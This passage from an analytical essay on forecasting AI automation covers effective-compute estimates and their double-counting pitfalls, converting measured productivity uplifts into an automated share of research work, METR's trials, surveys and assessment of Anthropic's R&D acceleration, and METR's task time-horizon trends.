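That last row is probably too high, because it applies Ho's current rate to years when developers did much less post-training. Ho also finds such rates hard to believe over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, even though the two designs are fairly similar. The third row allows for a recent acceleration, which Ho thinks is possible.

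A higher rate of algorithmic progress also means that effective compute will grow faster. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year if algorithms contribute a factor of 3, and by 1.7 OOM if they contribute a factor of 10.

### Mixing physical and effective FLOP

The easiest mistake to make with this scale is comparing a model's physical compute with a requirement stated for 2022 algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e26 physical FLOP in late 2026. The model seems to be 10 OOM short of a requirement of 1e36 FLOP. But if algorithms have improved threefold a year, it has 2.4e28 effective FLOP and is 7.6 OOM short.

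The error is 2.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), equal to more than two years of progress at 12-fold growth per year. It grows by about half an OOM each year and would have been 1.4 OOM for a model from the end of 2024. If the true rate of algorithmic progress has been 10-fold per year since 2022, the error is now 5 OOM.

The opposite mistake makes full automation look too close. An estimate that full automation would take 1e32 FLOP using 2026 methods already includes the algorithmic progress since 2022, so it should be compared with the physical 1e26 FLOP. Comparing it with 2.4e28 counts that progress twice.

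### Where a single number breaks down

Effective compute expresses every improvement as a multiplier on training compute. That simplification was reasonable when developers improved models mostly by pre-training them for longer on more text, but it fits current practice less well.

The rule of 6 leaves out post-training, which now includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Epoch AI, most developers used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training until about September 2024. The new reasoning models then matched earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Estimates based on pre-training alone therefore place current models too low, by around 1 OOM on tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Ho's rate of 10 times a year already includes this gain,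 so adding it to a forecast that uses that rate would count it twice.

The missing operations themselves matter less. Even if a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the physical total only doubles, which adds 0.3 OOM. Extrapolating the jump would also be a mistake, because the growth behind it probably can't last. By one estimate, developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected that they could sustain that rate for little more than a year.

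**Compute spent while answering.** Longer thinking can substitute for training compute, so a model that thinks for a long time can do more than its position on the scale suggests, perhaps by the 1 to 3 orders of magnitude that Davidson guessed. A forecaster can correct for this by moving the model up the scale or by lowering the compute requirement for full automation, but doing both would count the effect twice.

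The error is in the opposite direction if the training compute was itself inferred from benchmark scores, because long thinking raises the scores and makes the training run look larger than it was. Epoch AI declined to estimate o1's compute from its scores for this reason.

In **distillation**, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, which takes much less compute than training it from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual count leaves out the larger model's compute, so it understates the physical compute behind a distilled model.

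For the best models, distillation mainly causes errors by inflating the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. If researchers include distilled models in their data, they credit algorithms with compute savings that were possible only because somebody had already trained a larger model. Those savings help other developers catch up, but they don't let the leader train a more capable model with the same compute.

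The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach an existing level of capability has fallen. It finds a 16- to 60-fold drop per year for models from 2023 to 2025. Using that rate for the best models would probably place them much too high on the compute scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its data.

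Algorithmic progress has been faster on some kinds of work than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress can also differ between programming and mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

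Better data may explain much of this. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have increasingly chosen and created training data for the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge suspects that Meta's Llama 2 still recalls obscure internet forum posts from 2008 better than the much newer Qwen3. Nobody would pay for recall of old forum posts, but developers also have yet to collect data for plenty of work that people pay for.

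A rate measured on mathematics and coding therefore places models too high on the compute scale for estimating the share of all cognitive work they can do. Ho makes only a small deduction for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The deduction should be larger for an estimate of the whole economy than for one of AI research alone.

**Gains that grow with scale**

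An efficiency multiplier is supposed to be the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested this by trying to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed innovations from small models one at a time accounted for a factor of less than 10, and other innovations described in the literature added another factor of less than 10.

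Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain, measured in OOM, to these two changes. In their experiments, a modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16. The result is only suggestive, because they ran no experiments above 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated to 1e23.

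This can move the estimate in either direction. If developers have found new methods since 2022 that work best in very large runs, a multiplier measured on smaller models is too low for a run of 1e27 FLOP. But Transformers were already standard in 2022, so physical compute on a 2022 scale already includes the benefit of making them larger, and applying a rate measured against older designs counts that benefit twice. For the rate of 3 times a year, which rests on data going back to 2012, the double counting is probably the larger effect, so the estimate should be lower. If gains depend on scale in this way, algorithmic progress would also slow once developers could no longer afford much larger runs.

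### The error range

The corrections overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the uncertainty. A reasonable range for the best models of late 2026 is 1e28 to 1e31 effective FLOP, which is about 1 OOM below to 2 OOM above the central estimate of 1.4e29. The lower end is slightly below the effective compute of a run the size of Grok 4's if algorithms had improved by only a factor of 2 a year. The upper end allows for the recent acceleration in the table's third row and about half an OOM more for longer thinking. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it because Ho's newer estimate of algorithmic progress is much higher than the one behind the anchor.

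The limits are a judgement, since nobody has measured most of the corrections for current models. For a compute requirement of 1e36, these limits imply a remaining distance of 5 to 8 orders of magnitude.

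## Converting measured speedups into an automated share

A forecaster can also estimate the automated share from how much faster people work with AI. If a team with AI finishes a month's work in half a month, AI has in some sense done half of the work. This calculation depends on conditions that real research doesn't meet. The same measured speedup can imply that AI does 40% of the work or more than 90% of it.

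Nearly all the evidence comes from programmers and AI researchers, so the estimated automated share applies to software and AI research and is probably higher than the share for all cognitive work.

### From a speedup to a share

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI takes over 40 of them at almost no cost in time. The person finishes in 60 hours, or 1.67 times as fast. If AI does a share *f* of the work in this way, only 1 − *f* of the time remains, so:

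labour uplift = 1 / (1 − *f*)

This is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as a person, the uplift is 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). When AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the uplift is 1.8. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2, because the person still has to do the other half.

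Solving the first formula for the share gives *f* = 1 − 1/uplift. Errors in the measured uplift change the implied share most when the uplift is small. Uplifts of 1.2 and 1.5 imply shares of 17% and 33%, while uplifts of 10 and 12 imply 90% and 92%.

Using AI's help usually takes time. In GDPval, reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 27% of the time needed to do the task alone. If review takes that long, a doubling of speed would mean that AI produced 68% of the work, with an expert reviewing that part, instead of the 50% it would mean if review took no time.

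The same speedup can come from AI taking over some of the work or merely helping with it, so *f* is strictly the share that AI would have to take over to produce the measured speedup. It also excludes tasks that AI could readily do but hasn't been given.

### From labour to progress

Some of the best evidence is about how fast AI models improve, which depends on more than labour. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to combine the two is a Cobb–Douglas function:

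rate of progress = labour^α × research compute^(1−α)

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If research compute stays the same, an acceleration *A* in progress requires a labour uplift of *A*^(1/α), and putting that into Amdahl's law gives:

*f* = 1 − *A*^(−1/α)

METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses an exponent of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With that value, labour must speed up by a factor of 3.5 for progress to double.

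Uplift here refers to people working faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Employing four times as many people would usually achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

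### Substitution between tasks

Amdahl's law is exact only if the different kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. If each experiment needs a set amount of coding and of other work, then making coding instant lets the researcher do at most twice as many experiments. But a researcher whose coding takes no time might also write a simulation to avoid a long argument with a colleague, or test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Coding then replaces some of the work that still takes the researcher's time, and the uplift is greater than 1/(1 − *f*).

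Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as one kind of work replaces another more easily. In the model that Kwa uses, if AI does a share *f* of the original work for free and σ is below 1, the uplift is (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)). Even moderate substitution lowers the implied share considerably:

| Labour uplift | Share with fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Share with some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
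|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |

Kwa draws some evidence about σ from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and had to stay in fixed proportion to their other work, code output could at most have doubled, because the other work would have had to grow equally. With the same starting share and σ at 0.5, an eightfold increase requires coding to be 23 times as fast and to take only 17% of their time. A lower σ would require an even larger speedup and an even smaller share of time, which Kwa finds implausible, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

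For σ between 0.5 and 2, Kwa's estimate of the labour uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91, but this stability is a coincidence of the number 8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with high-stakes code. Even an uplift of 2.75 gives a share of 64% under Amdahl's law, although Kwa's model assumes that coding was 50% of the work and that AI helped with nothing else. The 14-point difference comes entirely from ignoring substitution.

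But lines of code are a shaky measure of output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, output really rose 4.4-fold and the labour uplift is around 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a program for visualising a project's to-do list. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure how its researchers now divide their time, which would help determine σ. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track this too, and that others build time-tracking software for it.

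### METR's trials of programmers

Randomised trials avoid the problem of judging what code is worth. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that 16 experienced open-source developers worked on. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The formula gives an automated share of minus 20% for this result. A share can't be negative, so one of the formula's conditions failed. Using AI took these developers more time than it saved. The models of early 2025 could probably do some of the tasks on their own, but a developer who doesn't know in advance which tasks those are also loses time on the failed attempts.

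METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had judged the results unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. Others took part but held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

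This selection can hide a large effect. Say a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes and does nothing for the others. The ten tasks take 6.25 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.6. If the developer leaves the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.

Parallel agents also made task times harder to measure. A developer who runs three AI agents for an hour on three different tasks may record an hour for each, though all three took one hour in total. METR concluded that newer models do speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested. So the first trial is weak evidence about current models, and the second gives at best a lower limit on the speedup.

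METR has since tried a design that avoids both problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

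Because nobody worked without AI, this figure is the ratio of Fable 5's uplift to Opus 4.6's. Fable 5 automated 44% of the task if Opus 4.6 automated none of it, and 61% if Opus 4.6 effectively automated 30%. The pilot covered only one task, and that task had an obvious measure of success, which suits AI well.

### What workers say

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and researchers can run them inside AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median reported speedup was a factor of 3. Three differently worded questions about the value of what they produced gave median factors between 1.4 and 2. Under Amdahl's law, the speed figure implies an automated share of 67%, and the value figures imply 29% to 50%.

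The two differ partly because AI leads people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project. Counting the hours this "saved" exaggerates the speedup. Value is the better input for the conversion because the automated share covers work people were paid to do in the base year.

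Even the answers about value are probably too high. In the 2025 trial, the only study METR knows of that compared workers' estimates with an experiment on the same people, the estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result. Of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

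Anthropic's employees report larger increases in output, with a median estimate of fourfold in March 2026. By November they were informally reporting a factor of about 12 with unreleased models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). These figures imply automated shares of 75% and 92%. The estimates may be partly right, since the employees have better models than anyone else and a lot of practice.

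But Anthropic's surveys have had obvious weaknesses. Those for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". When Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the true uplift was that large. Self-reports from AI companies are some evidence that the uplift is rising, but much weaker evidence of its size.

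### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

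Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

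When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

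METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need both to choose α. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

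Anthropic's public and private statements also differed slightly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

### The worked example

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the AI-driven acceleration is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.32 for METR's estimate with all developers included, and 2.44 for the top of its confidence interval. The formula then gives these automated shares:

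| α | Labour uplift needed for 1.7 | Share at 1.32 | Share at 1.7 | Share at 2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For an acceleration of 1.7, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 raises the automated share from 0.41 to 0.93. That range is wider than the one METR's whole confidence interval produces at the middle value of α, so a better measurement of the acceleration wouldn't narrow the estimated share much without a more precise value for the exponent α.

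The value of 0.2 only illustrates what happens if labour matters little. The value of 0.55 probably gives too low a share here, because Greenblatt's exponent describes software progress, while METR measured capability, which also rises with training compute. If training compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have accelerated by a factor of more than 1.7 to speed up capability growth that much.

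How much faster software progress has to be depends on the growth rates of algorithms and physical compute. If algorithms normally contribute a factor of 3 a year and physical compute a factor of 4, software progress has to be 2.6 times as fast. With factors of 10 and 5, it has to be 2.2 times as fast. At an exponent of 0.55, those speedups require a labour uplift of 4.2 to 5.6, which implies an automated share of 76% to 82%.

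Cotra makes a similar argument about a full doubling of progress. She estimates that software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She suggests the required uplift may now be about 10, which would put the automated share at 90%. Doubling progress with a tenfold uplift corresponds to an α of 0.3, so a low exponent can reflect several obstacles between labour and capability even when labour is important.

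An uplift of 10 is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's employees report and far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Kwa's figure is for the spring of 2026 and leaves out help with work other than coding, which accounts for some of the difference. How to interpret the rest depends on whether employees' impressions are a better guide to uplift than the amount of code they produce. The amount of code seems safer, despite its problems, because developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025.

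Full automation requires AI to do research without people directing or checking it, and by that standard AI's share of Anthropic's research is lower than these estimates. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might change. Much of the speedup must therefore come from AI that people direct and check.

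### Growth in research compute

The calculation so far assumes that research compute stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reason to depart from that trend. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code several times as fast, compute for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more of it.

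Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company also gives them *K* times as much research compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of that acceleration and compute for 45%. Of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points then come from AI's work and 36 from extra compute, so AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

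Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than it did during METR's comparison period. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether it has, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. Overall spending doesn't settle it either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, but some of that serves customers, and spending was already growing very fast during METR's comparison period.

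There are two reasonable replies. First, compute may be hard to expand. A company that has to take chips away from paying customers will add less than a factor of *K*, so AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Second, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too, and METR's 80% could be the right answer to what would have happened without AI.

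Only labour matters for estimating the automated share, though, so Tadepalli's point is important here. If compute rises in step with labour, the labour uplift equals the acceleration in software, as if α were 1. An acceleration of 1.7 then gives a share of 41%. Correcting for training compute raises the acceleration to between 2.2 and 2.6, and the share to about 55% to 60%. Kwa's uplift of 2.5 also falls between 2.2 and 2.6. The agreement may be luck, since both estimates are rough and cover different months, but a share near 60% doesn't require researchers to be ten times as fast.

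### AI help in the baseline

METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. The formula therefore gives the share of the remaining human work that has been automated since then. To get the total share, a forecaster has to multiply the later uplift by the uplift that already existed, then apply the formula to the result.

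In METR's survey, the median respondent thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. Multiplying the uplift of 2.6 from the worked example by 1.3 gives 3.4, which raises the automated share from 62% to 71%. But respondents estimated the 1.3 from memory a year later, and METR's first trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down around that time. If the March 2025 uplift were 1.1 instead, the share would rise only to 65%.

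This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about α and research compute. A fair range for the automated share of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 is 40% to 80%, counting work that people still check. The share for the whole economy is probably lower.

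## Using the length of tasks that AI can complete

Measured speedups depend on how well people use AI. A forecaster can avoid this problem by testing which whole tasks AI finishes without help, then estimating how much of a job consists of such tasks. METR's time horizons can be used for the first step. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The longest horizon of any public model rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

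Converting this trend into a compute requirement takes only a little arithmetic. It is much harder to decide whether full automation means completing tasks that take a month, a year or some other length of time, and this choice can change the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks, mostly from software engineering and AI research, that a program can score automatically. They take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. METR pays skilled people, typically four per task, to attempt them, and uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

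Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR (2026) fits a logistic curve to the decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

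*p* horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, so with a β of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which puts its 80% horizon at 1.2 hours.

A horizon of 27 hours measures the human labour that the model can replace, and the model itself usually finishes much faster (METR, 2026).

### From seven months to 3.6

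In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated some of the models in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
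|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Although the models hadn't changed, the estimates for old ones fell and those for recent ones rose, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models since 2024, it dropped from 109 days to 89. METR says the estimates probably changed because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

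By February 2026, too few of the test tasks were long enough to measure the newest models' horizons precisely. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but after Opus 4.6 she raised her guess to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

METR's next results came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's January guess, although the tasks had changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as far longer and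 more open-ended than the original ones.

Because the tasks keep changing, a growth rate calculated from two headline figures is unreliable. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months, while the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 27 in nine months implies one every 7.7 months. The second rate is much slower, probably because the 12-hour figure was too high. METR estimates that correcting errors in the task lengths alone might lower that figure by 25% to 40%.

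### From months to orders of magnitude

Effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOM), according to the estimate behind the late-2026 anchor. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months (0.3 years), each doubling has coincided with about 0.32 OOM of growth in effective compute (0.3 × 1.08). At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the figure was 0.63 OOM.

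A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Forecasters have used the other two thresholds in the table, 80 hours and 125 years.

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | OOM, doubling every 3.6 months | OOM, doubling every 7 months | Months from November 2026, at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 1 month | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 1 year | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 22 |
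| 125 years | 13.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 47 |

If the best models of late 2026 have 1.4e29 effective FLOP, models would reach a one-month horizon at about 1e30 effective FLOP and a one-year horizon at about 1.4e31. On Davidson's default curve, AI can do only 1% of tasks at 1e30 and less than 20% at 1.4e31.

The number of OOM needed depends on how fast effective compute has been growing. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year and physical compute grows 5-fold, each doubling of the horizon takes 0.51 OOM, and a horizon of one year of work is 3.2 OOM away instead of 2.0. The arrival date stays the same because effective compute also grows faster. A forecaster who uses one growth rate to calculate the OOM per doubling and another to convert OOM into a date will get a date that doesn't follow from either rate.

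The conversion also assumes that the recent relationship between compute and horizons will continue. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning very quickly while the doublings sped up, and they can't sustain that pace for long. If that scaling caused the speedup, future doublings may take more than 0.32 OOM each.

### Which horizon would be enough?

A one-year horizon may not be enough to replace a programmer, even though few programming tasks take a year. A model with that horizon still fails half of the year-long tasks, and an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs a much higher success rate.

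Suppose the employer wants a 99% success rate on tasks that take a person a day. With Opus 4.6's β of 0.6, the formula gives a required 50% horizon of about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of work, which is 3.0 OOM beyond 27 hours. With a β of 1, the required horizon falls to about 800 hours and the distance to 1.6 OOM. The lower β probably overstates the distance, because METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, β rose to nearly 1.

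Human workers don't succeed 99% of the time either. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes comparing a model with people directly, by finding the task length at which their success curves cross. People also fail more often at long tasks, so a model can match them at every length without having an unlimited 50% horizon. With METR's existing human results, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 is 444 billion minutes. It falls to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks. The estimated date at which AI matches people moves much less, from early to late 2026. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is now, but a sensible way to define the target.

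Cotra suggests that a modest horizon might also be enough because long projects break up into shorter ones. Debugging one failing test is hard to share between people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, and nobody does a project of several person-years as a single task. If that holds generally, AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. The 80-hour horizon in the table is only 0.5 OOM away, but "consistently" again means more than half the time. Doing 80-hour tasks with an 80% success rate requires a 50% horizon of about 800 hours if β is 0.6, which is 1.6 OOM away.

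Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Some tasks may not divide at all, such as a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. Projects that divide easily would then count as shorter, while the conjecture would still count as a year.

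For software, a reasonable threshold for full automation is a 50% horizon between one month and ten years of work. The lower end assumes that most projects can be split into shorter tasks and that AI only needs to be as reliable as people. The upper end allows for day-long tasks that nobody checks. On the benchmark, this range is 0.9 to 3.1 orders of magnitude beyond the best models of November 2026.

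### Does the trend bend upward?

If long projects really are bundles of short ones, going from a month to a year should take less new skill than going from an hour to a day. Each doubling would then need less compute than the one before. Suppose it needs a fixed fraction *r* of the previous amount. After *n* doublings, the total is:

OOM needed = 0.32 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 3.2 OOM however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. If *r* is 1 or more, no finite amount of compute makes the horizon infinite. Reaching a 125-year horizon takes 2.4 OOM if *r* is 0.9, 4.3 if it is 1, and 8.1 if it is 1.1.

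Forecasts are therefore extremely sensitive to the bend. Kwa found that changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecasting model that uses time horizons, could move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, so he left them out of METR's simpler forecasting model and started from a rough guess at current uplift instead.

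The existing data can't settle it either. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four fitted equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a 125-year horizon runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve that bends upward. The table's 47 months lead to October 2030, which is before the first interval but inside the second.

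One problem is that equal proportional increases in task length needn't be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty for AI rise with human completion time along a curve of any shape. They found the curve almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the line, and the next stretch could be unusually flat or steep. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can tell from a chart alone whether progress is exponential.

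A straight line is still the best default because it has fit several years of models. But extrapolating it by two or three doublings is much better supported than extrapolating it by thirteen.

### The critics' case

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results can't support any meaningful conclusion. His first complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. A program scores the answers, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, the environment doesn't change and no other people are involved. When METR's researchers rated their original tasks for messiness, no model they had tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but the gap between tidy and messy work remains. In METR's November tests, models were still weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

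Witkin also distrusts METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional network, got about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most participants couldn't expect to win. When METR compared such people with the engineers who maintained its own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast. If the same ratio applied to the November tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take an expert 1.5 to 5.4 hours. That would put the best models 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further back, or 0.8 to 1.4 OOM.

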